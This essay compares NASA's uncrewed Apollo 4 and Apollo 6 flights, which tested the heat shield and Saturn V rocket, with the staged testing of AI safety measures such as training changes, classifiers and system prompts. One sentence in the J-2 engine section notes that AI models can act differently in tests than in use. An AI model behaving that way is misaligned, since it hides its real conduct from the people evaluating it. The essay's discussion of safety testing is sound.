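# Uncrewed flight tests of the Apollo heat shield and the staged testing of AI safety changes

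## Testing a change before lives depend on it

A heat shield protects a spacecraft from the intense heat of re-entering the atmosphere. In November 1967 and April 1968, NASA flew two uncrewed capsules for the Apollo programme, which aimed to land people on the Moon. The flights were partly meant to show how the capsules' heat shields behaved near lunar-return speeds, before astronauts depended on such a shield at those speeds. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice when they change a measure that keeps a model from doing harm. They can apply the change everywhere at once, or first try it where a failure would have minor consequences. Apollo's usefulness as a template for them depends partly on why NASA needed to fly the shield at all.

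### The energy of a return from the Moon

An object's kinetic energy per kilogram is half the square of its speed, so energy rises faster than speed. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit travels at about 25,000 feet per second (7,620 metres per second) and has 29 million joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. For a return from the Moon, *The Aerothermodynamic Environment of the Apollo Command Module During Superorbital Entry*, by the NASA engineers Lee and Goodrich (1972), gives 36,500 ft/s (11,125 m/s) as the entry speed planned for the April 1968 flight. At that speed, the capsule has 62 million joules per kilogram. It is travelling 46 percent faster than a spacecraft in low Earth orbit and has 2.1 times as much energy to lose.

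Most of this energy goes into the air. In *Evaluation of Materials in Entry Heating Simulation*, a NASA paper from the years of Apollo's development, Brooks estimated that the vehicle takes in under 1 percent if it simply falls and about 3 percent if it uses aerodynamic lift, as Apollo did. Three percent of 62 million joules is still 1.9 million joules per kilogram of capsule, more than enough to melt a kilogram of aluminium.

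The rate at which heat arrives climbs faster than the energy does. FAA's *Returning from Space*, a teaching text from the US aviation regulator, gives an approximate formula for the heat that hot air transfers by flowing past the vehicle:

heating rate ≈ 1.83 × 10⁻⁴ × V³ × √(ρ/r)

Here V is speed in metres per second, ρ is air density, r is the vehicle's nose radius, and the result is in watts per square metre. Because heating rises with the cube of speed, a capsule at lunar-return speed heats about three times as fast as one at orbital speed in air of the same density. At these speeds the compressed air in front of the capsule also becomes hot enough to glow, and the formula omits the heat from this radiation. In a 2005 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the Apollo heating engineer Robert Ried attributed about half of the peak heating to it.

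### How an ablative shield works

An ablative heat shield chars and wears away in a controlled manner, carrying heat off with it. Brooks describes this process, called ablation, for the kind of material that Apollo used, a plastic resin filled with powder, fibres or cloth. When heat reaches a layer of resin, the resin breaks down into gas and a carbon residue called char. This breakdown absorbs a small part of the total heat. The gas then seeps outward through the char, picking up more heat, and enters the thin layer of air next to the surface. There it holds back the hot flow that would otherwise heat the shield by contact, though it does much less to block heat arriving as radiation. The char also grows hot enough to radiate a large amount of heat away. Oxygen and the force of the passing air wear the char down from the outside as new char forms beneath it, and the remaining intact resin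 insulates the structure underneath.

Apollo's heat shield material, Avcoat, was an epoxy resin with quartz fibres and tiny hollow plastic spheres. Workers injected it by hand into some 370,000 cells of a fibreglass honeycomb on the capsule's steel shell, according to *Ablators*, a 2019 history of such materials by the NASA engineer Venkatapathy. A core sample from Apollo 10, which orbited the Moon in 1969, shows that the shield was about two inches thick at that spot and had charred about one inch deep.

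### Steep and shallow entries

A returning spacecraft has to enter the atmosphere within a limited range of angles and speeds, called the entry corridor. If it comes in above the corridor (an overshoot), it may skip back out into space. If it comes in below (an undershoot), it slows down and heats up too quickly.

Conditions also vary considerably inside the corridor, and engineers describe them with two quantities. The heating rate is the heat reaching a unit of surface each second, and the heat load is the total over the whole entry. On a steep path the capsule reaches dense air while still moving very fast, so the heating is intense but brief. On a shallow path the heating rate is lower, but the capsule spends so much longer in thin air that the heat load is greater. Lee and Goodrich report that NASA therefore designed the Apollo shield around two calculated paths, a long overshoot path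 for the greatest heat load and a sharp undershoot path for the greatest heating rates.

*Atmospheric Entry Studies for Saturn Missions* (Prabhu, Allen and colleagues, 2013) summarises the usual design rule that the peak heating rate helps to select a shield's material and the total heat load determines its thickness. A shield could therefore withstand a high peak rate but fail under a high total load, or the reverse.

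The FAA text disagrees on one point. It treats the heat load as dependent on speed alone, on the grounds that a vehicle has the same energy to lose whatever its angle. That is correct for the energy lost, but the vehicle absorbs only a small share of it, and the share changes with the path. One can check this with the text's own formula. For a capsule without lift, descending at a constant angle γ through air that thickens exponentially, it gives

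peak heating rate ∝ V³ × √(sin γ)

heat load ∝ V² ÷ √(sin γ)

where V is now the speed at entry. If sin γ becomes four times as large, the peak rate doubles and the load halves. Apollo's lift bent its path, so these exact proportions do not carry over, but the direction of the trade-off does. It also means that a single flight cannot put a shield through both extremes.

### What ground tests could reproduce

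NASA tested Apollo materials and models in every kind of facility it could find, but none reproduced a whole entry. Brooks thought exact duplication "out of the question", mainly because of the gas pressures a test chamber would have to hold. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes similar compromises.

| Facility | What it could supply | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Wind tunnel | Good measurements of pressure and of how heating varies around a model | The energy of the air at entry speed |
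| Ballistic range, a gun that fires a small model | Realistic speed and energy | Size; measurements were very difficult |
| Shock tube, which sends a burst of hot gas down a pipe | The right energy, for studying hot air | Time; most tests lasted microseconds |
| Arc jet, a stream of gas heated by an electric arc | High energy for minutes at a time, enough to test a shield material | Full-size specimens, and gas in the same state as in flight |

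The usual solution was to run a series of tests, each reproducing a few of the flight conditions, and combine the results by calculation. This could make a material look worse or better than it was. Brooks gives the example of a nylon-based ablator tested in a low-energy stream of air. Oxygen attacked its char more severely than it would in flight, so an experimenter might have rejected the material in favour of a silicone one that was no better over much of the heating range. Other machines reached high energies, but their flow was so thin that it exerted little friction on the surface, and a fragile char could survive when it would have broken away in a real entry.

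Shock tube measurements showed that air just behind the shock wave, before its energy had settled into balance, radiated about a hundred times as intensely as the air further back. Ried says in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that this led to a published conclusion that nobody could return from the Moon alive. But the layer responsible was also about a hundred times thinner at the pressures Apollo would meet, and it turned out to contribute slightly less radiation than the settled air.

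Extrapolating from ground data was even less reliable. Before one small flight test of a charring ablator at about 28,000 ft/s, several organisations used the available measurements to predict the outcome. Brooks reports that one expected the shield to survive, another expected it to fail before peak heating, and most expected it to fail near the end. He concluded that final verification of a design had to come from flight.

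NASA tested small models before a full-size capsule. According to the spaceflight-history site Drew Ex Machina, Project FIRE sent two packages into the atmosphere in 1964 and 1965, at 11,574 and 11,350 m/s. Each was shaped like the Apollo capsule and about one-sixth of its size. They carried layers of beryllium fitted with temperature sensors, so they mainly measured the heating, which was somewhat lower than predicted. They could not show how the Apollo shield itself would respond.

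For that, NASA needed a qualification test, which is meant to show that a design meets its requirements under the conditions of use. A full-scale flight exposes the actual shield, including the joints and recesses around windows, vents and antennas, to heat, pressure and airflow together for the proper length of time. According to Venkatapathy, a flight in February 1966 qualified the shield for return from orbit, and Apollo 4 qualified it for return from the Moon in November 1967. He also repeats a warning from the Apollo engineers that flight tests had caused unwarranted concern when their conditions did not closely represent the design conditions. Leaving out the crew reduced the harm a failure could do and did little to make the test less realistic, since the heat on the shield is much the same with or without people aboard.

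### How developers train, change and release AI models

An AI language model is a computer program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. The developer typically starts with random weights and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts them a little at a time, so that the program gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training then shape how the model answers. People or other models score sample responses, and the procedure shifts the weights towards producing the kinds of responses that score well.

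The designers of an engineered system, such as a heat shield, specify each part, its material and its purpose. The developers of a trained system, such as an AI model, specify the data, the scoring and the training procedure, and the system's behaviour results from these without anyone having designed it part by part. This difference affects how far a successful test result can be generalized.

Here, a safety measure is anything a developer adds or changes to make a model safer. Developers can train the model further, for example to refuse to help someone build a weapon. Because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, this training may also change answers that have nothing to do with weapons. Developers can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The classifier can miss a disguised request or block a harmless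 one. They can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's text. An edit takes minutes to make or undo, but the model may not follow the instructions reliably. They can also set an access rule, which limits who may use a model or what they may use it for. For example, a company might offer certain hacking-related functions only to security professionals whose identity it has checked.

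Developers usually release a new model or safety measure to a small or low-risk group before a larger or higher-risk one, an approach called staged deployment. They first run internal tests, using prepared questions, simulated tasks and people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Employees may then begin to use the model or measure in their own work. Selected customers or outside testers get limited access next, and general release eventually follows. Companies sometimes skip or merge steps.

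AI developers have one advantage over NASA. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually restore the previous version within hours of discovering a fault, while a crew partway through reentry has no second heat shield. The company loses this advantage if it has published the weights for anyone to download, and restoring the old version does not prevent harm that occurs before somebody notices the fault.

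Apollo's example raises the questions of whether a low-stakes trial of an AI system can find faults and whether a clean result justifies high-stakes use. The answers can differ. An arc jet could expose a poor ablator even though it fell well short of a real entry, but an ablator that survived the arc jet might still have lost its char in flight.

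## Apollo 4: the revised heat shield at lunar-return speed

NASA built two versions of the Apollo command module, the cone-shaped capsule that carried the crew. Block I was the earlier design, and Block II was revised for lunar missions. The revised heat shield first entered the atmosphere at lunar-return speed on 9 November 1967, during the Apollo 4 flight. No complete Block II capsule had flown yet, so NASA put most of the new shield on a Block I capsule. The result therefore applied to crewed lunar flights only to the extent that the test capsule and its flight path resembled theirs.

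### What changed in Block II

In May 1967, NASA gave a US House committee a list of differences between the two versions. The list, *Block II vs. Block I Apollo Spacecraft*, has four entries for the heat shield: redistributed ablator thickness, a truncated apex, a relocated umbilical, and flush antennas.

The ablator's thickness mattered because some parts of the shield were heated much more than others as the capsule flew blunt end first, tilted at about 25 degrees to the oncoming air. Extra ablator added weight, but a spot that was too thin could let heat through to the steel underneath. Hillje (1969) reports in *Entry Aerodynamics at Lunar Return Conditions* that the ablator on the blunt end of the Apollo 4 capsule was about 2.7 inches (6.9 cm) thick near the stagnation point, where the oncoming air comes to rest against the shield, and 1.5 to 1.6 inches at the edges.

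The other changes affected the shield's shape. Lee and Goodrich explain that engineers cut the apex flat so that the capsule could dock with another spacecraft. On Block I, the housing for the umbilical stuck out on the leeward side, but Block II had a recess on the windward side instead, where the heating was greater. The umbilical is the bundle of wires and pipes that connects the command module to the service module, the section behind it that holds the main engine and most of the supplies. Block II also lacked Block I's curved antennas, which projected into the airflow.

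An opening, step or projection can disturb the hot gas flowing over a heat shield and heat one spot more than its surroundings, so NASA needed to test these features as well as the ablator.

### Project FIRE and the flights of 1966

NASA approached lunar-return speed in steps. The small Project FIRE packages had already reached it in 1964 and 1965, and their readings became part of the method for predicting Apollo's heating. Lee and Goodrich combined these readings with laboratory data to estimate the radiation from the unsettled air just behind the shock wave.

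Full-size capsules flew next, at lower speeds. In 1966, two Block I command modules flew without crews on the Saturn IB, a smaller rocket than the one for lunar missions. *Heat-Transfer Rate and Pressure Measurements Obtained During Apollo Orbital Entries* (Lee, Bertin and Goodrich, 1970) explains that NASA had AS-201 enter the atmosphere steeply to produce a high heating rate, and AS-202 at a shallow angle to produce a high heat load.

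| | AS-201 | AS-202 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 February 1966 | 25 August 1966 |
| Speed at entry, relative to the Earth | 25,173 ft/s | 27,200 ft/s |
| Angle below the horizontal | 9.03° | 3.53° |
| Peak heating rate | 164 Btu/ft²/s | 83 Btu/ft²/s |
| Heat load | 6,889 Btu/ft² | 20,862 Btu/ft² |

A British thermal unit (Btu) is about 1,055 joules, so 1 Btu/ft²/s is about 11.4 kilowatts per square metre. The steeper of the two 1966 flights had twice the peak heating rate of the other but a third of its heat load. Both were far from lunar-return conditions. Measured relative to the Earth, Apollo 4 entered at about 35,300 ft/s, and the 1966 capsules had only 51 and 59 percent of its kinetic energy per kilogram.

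The measurements on the two flights were only partly successful. Pressures on the blunt end agreed well with wind-tunnel results, and existing theory predicted the heating of the cone adequately. But an electrical fault on AS-201 ended its heating data about 86 seconds after entry began, and Lee and colleagues obtained no valid heating data from the blunt end of either capsule. The sensors there were stacks of thin graphite wafers that the airflow would strip off one by one as the surrounding ablator wore down and exposed them.

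NASA redesigned these sensors for Apollo 4. According to Lee and Goodrich, the new sensors were ready in time to install but not to calibrate, so engineers calibrated them with ground tests after the flight.

Engineers did revise one prediction after the 1966 flights. Smooth airflow over a surface becomes turbulent, and heats the surface more, once a quantity called the Reynolds number passes some threshold. Engineers had set that threshold at 150,000 for air flowing along the capsule's surface. The 1966 data suggested that turbulence might begin at a lower value, so Lee and Goodrich used 80,000 in their predictions for the faster flights.

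### The flight of 9 November 1967

Apollo 4 was the first flight of the Saturn V, the rocket for lunar missions, so it tested the rocket and the heat shield together. According to NASA's *Apollo 4 Mission Report* (1968), the capsule had a Block II heat shield but kept the rounded Block I apex and the Block I umbilical on the leeward side, with a ramp in front of the umbilical to protect it from heating at lunar-return speed. To test the Block II umbilical location, engineers built a simulated cavity into the windward side of the cone. They also fitted two of the six Block II handrails and a panel that simulated part of a new hatch.

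The capsule reached lunar-return speed without going near the Moon.

| Time after launch (hours:minutes) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:11 | The rocket's third stage puts the spacecraft into an orbit about 100 nautical miles high |
| 3:11 | The third stage fires again for five minutes, simulating a departure for the Moon |
| 3:28 | The spacecraft's own engine fires for 16 seconds, raising the highest point of its path to 9,769 nautical miles (18,092 km) |
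| About 3:30 to 8:00 | Cold soak |
| 8:11 | The engine fires for 4 minutes 41 seconds, accelerating the spacecraft towards the Earth |
| 8:18 | The command module separates from the service module |
| 8:19 | The command module reaches 400,000 feet (122 km), where NASA counted entry as beginning |
| 8:37 | It lands in the Pacific near Hawaii |

During the cold soak, the spacecraft held one orientation relative to the Sun for about four and a half hours, with the hatch window pointed directly at the Sun and the thickest side of the heat shield in shadow. NASA wanted the shield to enter the atmosphere with a large temperature difference across it, because uneven temperatures would stress and distort it before entry heating began. Shortly before entry, one sensor at the bondline, where the ablator joins the steel, read −75 °F (−59 °C) on the shaded side of the cone, and another read 110 °F (43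 °C) on the sunlit side.

The long engine burn then added to the speed the capsule gained by falling. Orbital mechanics implies that a capsule coasting back from that height would enter the atmosphere at roughly 32,000 ft/s. NASA planned for 36,333 ft/s, but the engine ran longer than intended, and NASA reported an entry speed of 36,629 ft/s (11,165 m/s). A command from the ground shut the engine down about ten seconds after the onboard computer had signalled the end of the burn. Hillje later put the entry speed at 36,545 ft/s, 0.2 percent below the reported figure.

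The capsule entered at 6.93 degrees below the horizontal, 0.20 degrees shallower than NASA had predicted. Its centre of gravity was off to one side, which kept it tilted and gave it some lift. The computer steered by rolling the capsule to point the lift up, down or sideways. After the first period of heavy braking, the computer pointed the lift downwards for about 22 seconds and then upwards again. The capsule climbed to about 241,600 feet (74 km) before its final descent, so the shield went through two pulses of heating. Peak deceleration was 7.27 g, below the predicted 8.34 g, and the capsule landed about ten nautical miles from its target.

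### Predicted and flight-derived heating

NASA gives three sets of values for a reference point near the edge of the blunt end.

| | Peak heating rate (Btu/ft²/s) | Heat load (Btu/ft²) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the flight | 594 | 37,777 |
| Updated method, planned path | 422 | 34,750 |
| Flight-derived value | 430 | 38,150 |

The predicted rate fell from 594 to 422 because NASA had cut its estimate of radiation from the hot air by about half. Roughly 15 percentage points of that cut came from better knowledge of how hot air emits radiation. Another 20 came from including the cooling of the air as it radiates, which makes it radiate less, and the remaining 15 from including the curve of the shock wave.

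The revision cut the peak heating rate by 172 Btu/ft²/s, a much larger effect than it had on the heat load. If the radiative part fell by exactly half, radiation made up about 344 of the original 594 Btu/ft²/s, or 58 percent. The same calculation puts radiation at only 16 percent of the original heat load. Radiation was intense but brief, so the error mattered most for the steep entries that produce the highest rates.

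The updated prediction of 422 is close to the flight value of 430, but the match is weaker evidence for the method than it seems because the flight value was not read directly from a sensor. NASA called it a "calculated" rate, and Lee and Goodrich describe the corresponding heat load as theoretical. The comparison therefore mainly shows how the calculation changed when engineers replaced the planned path with the actual one. The faster and shallower entry raised the load by 10 percent and the peak rate by 2 percent. NASA needed data from the instruments to test the method itself.

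### What the instruments confirmed

Apollo 4 carried four radiometers to measure radiation from the hot air. The two on the cone detected nothing, as NASA had predicted. One of the two on the blunt end produced no useful data. The other, at the stagnation point, measured less than half the predicted values during the first pulse of heating and as much as five times the predicted values during the second. In January 1968, NASA reported that it did not understand the discrepancies.

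Engineers later tested small copies of the radiometer on the ground, mounting them in Apollo ablator and exposing them to radiation from an electric arc. Lee and Goodrich report that the copies showed the same dip near peak heating and a similar drift afterwards. They attributed the dip to fairly cool gas from the ablator, which briefly filled the radiometer's cavity and absorbed some of the infrared radiation. The drift came from temperature changes in the ablator around the instrument. Outside those two periods, they found that the readings agreed well with the updated predictions.

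This supports the revised radiation model, but the instrument was least reliable near peak heating, when its readings mattered most. Its quartz window also blocked ultraviolet radiation, so it measured only visible and infrared, and engineers had to rely on theory for the ultraviolet.

The redesigned wafer sensors measured total heating on the blunt end. Eight of the eleven gave usable data for the first 40 to 50 seconds of entry, and most agreed only approximately with predictions that allowed for the gas flowing out of the ablator. The sensors had not been calibrated before the flight, and at high heating rates, corrections for heat losses and uncertain material properties made up 40 to 50 percent of the total measurement.

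The flight also showed far lower pressure and heating on the windward side of the cone than wind-tunnel tests had indicated. Lee and Goodrich thought that gas from the ablator on the blunt end was probably flowing back over the cone and changing the air close to its surface, although they had not confirmed this. The lower heating was harmless, but the discrepancy shows why NASA wanted a full-scale flight, since tests of each part of the shield alone could miss an interaction between two parts.

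### What the recovered shield showed

Engineers got the most direct evidence about the shield by cutting cores from its blunt end and comparing them with readings from temperature sensors at different depths.

The surface had reached nearly 5,000 °F (2,760 °C) and formed a strong layer of char. NASA found less surface erosion than expected, with none along the joints in the ablator. The deepest char was 0.88 inches (2.2 cm), compared with a prediction of about 1.25 inches. It was close to the reference point near the edge of the blunt end. The ablator there was originally about 1.6 inches thick, according to Hillje's figures, so roughly half of it had charred.

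The bondline temperature was the most important result for crew safety. The steel there reached a maximum of 150 °F (66 °C) on the blunt end, far below the 438 °F (226 °C) that NASA had predicted for the same location.

These margins arose partly because NASA had made the char and bondline predictions with the older heating estimate, which overstated the radiation. Even an ablator that performed exactly as NASA assumed would have charred less and stayed cooler than predicted, because less heat reached it. The flight showed that the shield had ample margin on this path, but the gap between 438 °F and 150 °F does not measure how much better the material was than NASA had assumed.

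Another comparison avoided this problem because it didn't require an estimate of how much heat had reached the surface. NASA entered the temperatures from a sensor 0.05 inches below the surface of the cone into its ablation program and used the program to calculate the temperatures deeper down. The results agreed with the readings from sensors at those depths, which supported the program's treatment of heat moving through Avcoat. However, heating on the cone was much milder than on the blunt end.

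The openings and projections also survived. Some wires in the simulated umbilical cavity were slightly damaged, but none appeared to have melted. The surrounding frame was hotter, with a heating rate up to twice that of a smooth area seven inches downstream. Between 0.12 and 0.50 inches of ablator wore away behind the pads that joined the command and service modules, but seven bondline sensors near the pads detected no temperature rise.

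### How much of the design range the flight covered

Lee and Goodrich compare Apollo 4 with the two calculated paths NASA had used to design the shield: the undershoot path for heating rate and the overshoot path for heat load.

| Path | Peak heating rate (Btu/ft²/s) | Heat load (Btu/ft²) |
|---|---|---|
| Undershoot design path | 698 | 23,300 |
| Apollo 4 | 430 | 38,150 |
| Overshoot design path | 190 | 41,203 |

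Apollo 4 reached 93 percent of the maximum design heat load but only 62 percent of the maximum design heating rate. These figures seem to conflict with the mission report, in which NASA described the entry as "the most severe combination of the two extreme operational conditions" possible on a lunar return.

The two accounts are consistent if "combination" refers to a high heating rate and a high heat load in the same entry. No single path could reach both extremes, so NASA aimed for the middle of the corridor. Apollo 4's heat load was 64 percent greater than the undershoot path's, and its peak heating rate was more than twice the overshoot path's. According to Lee and Goodrich, NASA chose this compromise to qualify the shield with one mission.

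Whether Apollo 4 had the most severe combination of peak heating rate and heat load depends on how the combinations are ranked. Multiplying the two, for example, gives almost equal results for Apollo 4 and the undershoot path. Even if Apollo 4's combination was the most severe, that would not mean the shield had withstood every condition in its design range.

The 62 percent figure may be too low. It is the ratio of a flight value that includes the reduced radiation estimate to a design value of 698. Lee and Goodrich do not specify which radiation estimate the design value includes. If the design value includes the older estimate, the fairer comparison is with NASA's pre-flight estimate of 594, which is 85 percent of 698 and still leaves the highest design rate untested in flight.

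NASA had to rely on theory and ground tests for the rest. Engineers could test only small samples of Avcoat at higher heating rates in an arc jet, but they could use the ablation program to calculate what would happen to the full shield. Apollo 4 made the calculation more credible because engineers could check parts of it against a real entry. Without the program, a clean result would have been evidence only for paths close to the one NASA had flown. An AI developer's equivalent of the program would be a tested theory of how a model behaves in situations that the trial left out.

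*An Investigation of Ablation Behavior of Avcoat 5026-39/M* (Crouch and Walberg, 1969) discusses ground and flight tests in which Avcoat wore away unexpectedly fast under severe conditions. The tests showed that engineers could not assume the material would keep behaving the same way as conditions became harsher. They did not show that the shield was unsafe, because the pressures on the Avcoat's surface were higher than any NASA expected during an Apollo entry.

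Later crewed flights stayed well within the heat load that Apollo 4 had tested, because returning crews flew much shorter paths through the atmosphere than the design allowed for. The greatest heat load on any lunar return was about 28,000 Btu/ft², and Apollo 4's was more than a third higher. NASA could not have counted on a shorter path in 1967, since an emergency or bad weather at the landing site might have required a longer one.

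### The new hatch and the flat apex

In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts, and NASA then developed a side hatch that crews could open quickly. The new hatch had a different gap and seal, and hot gas might get through them. The Apollo 4 capsule still had its old hatch, so engineers replaced the hatch window with a panel that reproduced the new gap and seal.

NASA found the panel's seal essentially unchanged and the ablator beside the gap only slightly damaged. Heating in the gap was about a tenth of the predicted level. These results supported the design of the gap and seal on the sheltered side of the capsule, but the panel could not show how the complete hatch would fit, move or respond to stress. The complete hatch first flew in April 1968 on Apollo 6, again without a crew.

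The flat apex did not fly on Apollo 4. NASA planned to qualify it for return from orbit on Spacecraft 101, the first Block II capsule due to fly, and for return from the Moon by analysis alone. NASA considered the Block II shield qualified at speeds similar to Apollo 4's, but left complete certification for crewed lunar return until it had more analysis and the data from Spacecraft 101.

There was a reasonable case for accepting this. The apex was at the opposite end of the capsule from the greatest heating. Apollo 4's forward section, which included the rounded apex, came back with only slight charring on one side. Lee and Goodrich found that heating rates in the sheltered region behind the blunt end were only about 1 to 2 percent of the rate at the stagnation point. So an error in predicting the effect of a flat apex would have had to be very large to endanger the capsule. The Block II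 umbilical recess was on the hotter windward side, and NASA had tested a full-size mock-up of it without a crew.

The last uncrewed Apollo flight in NASA's *Apollo Program Summary Report* (1975) is Apollo 6, which also used a Block I capsule. The next flight, Apollo 7, carried three astronauts into Earth orbit in Spacecraft 101 in October 1968. The first flight of a complete Block II spacecraft was therefore crewed, although returning from Earth orbit was much less demanding than returning from the Moon. The flat apex first entered the atmosphere at lunar-return speed two months later, on Apollo 8, which also carried a crew.

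## Apollo 6: a failed test and a crew on the next rocket

NASA flew one more Apollo capsule without a crew before crewed flights began. Apollo 6 lifted off on 4 April 1968 on the second Saturn V, and all three of the rocket's stages had serious faults. NASA still put astronauts on the third Saturn V that December, after testing the repairs only on the ground.

### The flight of 4 April 1968

The plan for Apollo 6 was more ambitious than Apollo 4's. According to NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968), the third stage was to restart after two orbits and send the spacecraft onto a path reaching beyond the Moon's distance. The spacecraft's own engine was to turn it back soon afterward, then fire again near the end of the flight so that the capsule entered the atmosphere at 36,500 ft/s.

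The first problem began 110 seconds after launch. For about 30 seconds, the rocket stretched and compressed along its length about five times a second, a vibration engineers call pogo. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, reports vibrations of up to 0.6 g in each direction inside the command module. NASA had set a limit of 0.25 g for crews in Gemini, the two-person programme before Apollo. During the vibration, more than three square metres of outer skin broke off the adapter, the section that housed the lunar module, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities.

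The second stage had five J-2 engines, which burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Engine 2 lost some thrust 319 seconds after launch and shut down at 413 seconds. Engine 3 stopped just over a second later, although nothing was wrong with it. Workers had crossed the control wires for the two engines' oxygen valves, so the shutdown of engine 2 closed the valve on engine 3. The guidance program allowed for the loss of only one engine, but the rocket stayed under control. The other three engines burned 58 seconds longer than planned, and the third stage burned 29 seconds longer. The spacecraft reached an orbit between 178 and 367 km high instead of a circular one at 185 km.

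The third stage's single J-2 engine then failed to restart. Controllers switched to a prepared alternative, separating the spacecraft and firing its engine for 442 seconds to climb to about 22,200 km. This left too little propellant for the last burn, and the capsule entered at 32,830 ft/s (10,007 m/s) instead of the planned 36,500 ft/s. It had (32,830 ÷ 36,500)², or about 81 percent, of the planned kinetic energy per kilogram.

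NASA counted nine of the rocket's sixteen primary objectives as fully met, six as partly met and one, the restart, as missed. *Moonport* quotes George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, calling the flight "in balance, a successful mission" at the launch site and later saying it "will have to be defined as a failure".

### What the slower entry showed about the shield

The loss of speed would have hurt the heat-shield programme more if Apollo 4 had not already brought a shield back at lunar-return speed. Lee and Goodrich report that NASA had originally scheduled Apollo 6 as a backup for qualifying the shield. Apollo 6 flew too slowly to have replaced Apollo 4 if that flight had failed.

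| | Apollo 4 | Apollo 6 | Apollo 6 as a share of Apollo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry speed (ft/s) | 36,628 | 32,830 | 90% |
| Kinetic energy per kilogram (million joules) | 62 | 50 | 80% |
| Heat load (Btu/ft²) | 38,150 | 28,274 | 74% |
| Peak heating rate (Btu/ft²/s) | 430 | 209 | 49% |

The peak heating rate fell much further than the energy did, partly because radiation from the hot air drops steeply as speed falls. Lee and Goodrich's predictions for radiative heating were about a tenth of those for lunar-return speed. The radiometers' background noise was as large as the signal, and something had partly blocked one radiometer's opening. So although Apollo 6 had four-fifths of the energy, it provided almost no check on the radiation estimates, which were among the least certain results from Apollo 4.

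The slower entry did provide evidence about why the pressure was low on the windward side of the cone. At peak heating, the pressure was about a third of the wind-tunnel value on Apollo 4 and as low as half of it on Apollo 6. The discrepancy was smaller when the heating was milder, as expected if gas from the ablator caused it.

The heat shield survived, and NASA found that the complete quick-opening hatch had worked satisfactorily. Crews could therefore use a hatch design that had been tested in flight, although not at the full heating of a lunar return.

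### Why Apollo 4 gave little warning of pogo

Mueller explained pogo to Congress by comparing the rocket to a tuning fork and its propellant pipes to organ pipes. An engine's thrust always fluctuates a little, which shakes the rocket. The shaking changes the pressure in the pipes that feed the engines, and this alters the thrust again. Larsen's *NASA Experience with Pogo in Human Spaceflight Vehicles* gives the frequency of the first-stage engines' fluctuations as about 5.5 cycles per second. The rocket's natural frequency rose as it burned propellant and became lighter. Once the two frequencies matched, the thrust fluctuations and the shaking could strengthen each other.

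The companies that built the stages had certified them as free of pogo, but Larsen reports that they based their calculations on inadequate data. Engineers had studied how bubbles in the pumps changed the frequency of the pipes but had neglected the pumps' tendency to amplify pressure changes.

Apollo 4, the first Saturn V flight, might have exposed the error, but its pogo was only about a third as strong as Apollo 6's. According to Larsen, engineers overlooked it until they went back to the data after Apollo 6. But *Chariots for Apollo* says they had observed it, and cites NASA's January 1968 report on Apollo 4 for a measurement of 0.1 g. The accounts could both be right if engineers recorded the vibration without recognising it as a warning.

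The cargo was probably one reason for the difference. *Chariots for Apollo* says that Apollo 4 carried "a hunk of junk" to stand in for the weight of the lunar module, while Apollo 6 carried a test article with the shape and weight of a real one. This changed how the mass at the top of the rocket was distributed. NASA had also altered the masses of other parts of the spacecraft, but Larsen puts the net difference in weight at only 100 pounds (45 kg). Later analysis showed that these small changes had raised the gain of the feedback loop by more than 50 percent.

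Other differences may have contributed. Urquhart (2010), in *Selected Saturn V History*, reports that Apollo 4 had flexible oxygen ducts, which helped to suppress pogo. Apollo 6 had rigid ducts because the flexible ones were difficult to manufacture. Investigators also found that workers had accidentally tuned two of Apollo 6's first-stage engines to the same frequency, when all five should have differed. It is unclear how much each factor mattered. But Apollo 4 was an easier test than anyone realised, because its rocket and cargo differed from later ones in ways that seemed unimportant at the time.

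### Why ground firings missed the weak fuel line

The engine failures had a different cause. Each J-2 had an igniter, a small chamber whose flame lit the main one. Hydrogen reached the igniter through a narrow line with a flexible section called a bellows. NASA concluded that this line had leaked on engine 2, leaving the igniter with too much oxygen for its fuel. The flame became so hot that it eroded the injector, which feeds propellant into the main chamber, until the engine failed. On the third stage, a similar leak probably began during the first burn and kept the engine from restarting.

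Engineers had fired these engines many times on the ground without finding the weakness, partly because liquid hydrogen is cold enough to freeze or liquefy the air around a pipe. NASA's anniversary article *50 Years Ago* explains that frost protected the bellows from vibration, and *Chariots for Apollo* adds that liquid air on the outside of the bellows damped its movement. In space there was no air, so the bellows shook freely. When Rocketdyne, which made the engine, tested eight lines in a vacuum, all eight broke at the bellows.

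More firings in air would not have helped, because the air would have protected the line each time. AI developers have a similar difficulty with models that act differently in tests. Apollo 4's J-2 engines had worked in space, including during the third-stage restart, so even a successful flight could not rule out a line failure on the next.

### The decision to put a crew on the third rocket

NASA's November 1967 plan included three uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first crewed one. On 24 April 1968, Apollo's programme director, Samuel Phillips, recommended putting a crew on the third rocket. He thought engineers understood the faults well enough to correct them by the end of the year or early 1969. NASA's administrator, James Webb, approved the change three days later.

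NASA's *55 Years Ago* reports that if engineers could not fix the rocket in time, it would fly without a crew and carry a dummy spacecraft. Webb was also approving a much less ambitious mission than the one that flew, with the crew testing the command module and lunar module in low Earth orbit. NASA's managers did not propose sending Apollo 8 to the Moon until August.

NASA had strong reasons to skip a test flight. President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and NASA had already cancelled a second uncrewed test of the lunar module in March. Time magazine reported that dropping the third uncrewed Saturn V flight would save about $280 million and avoid further delay. It also quoted Webb replying to suggestions that money, politics or the race with the Soviet Union might have influenced him. He said his instructions from two presidents were "not to go until we were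 ready".

The engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, who were responsible for the rocket, considered flying a crew without fixing the pogo. They asked colleagues in Houston whether astronauts could have withstood the vibration on Apollo 6. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme there, replied that it was intolerable.

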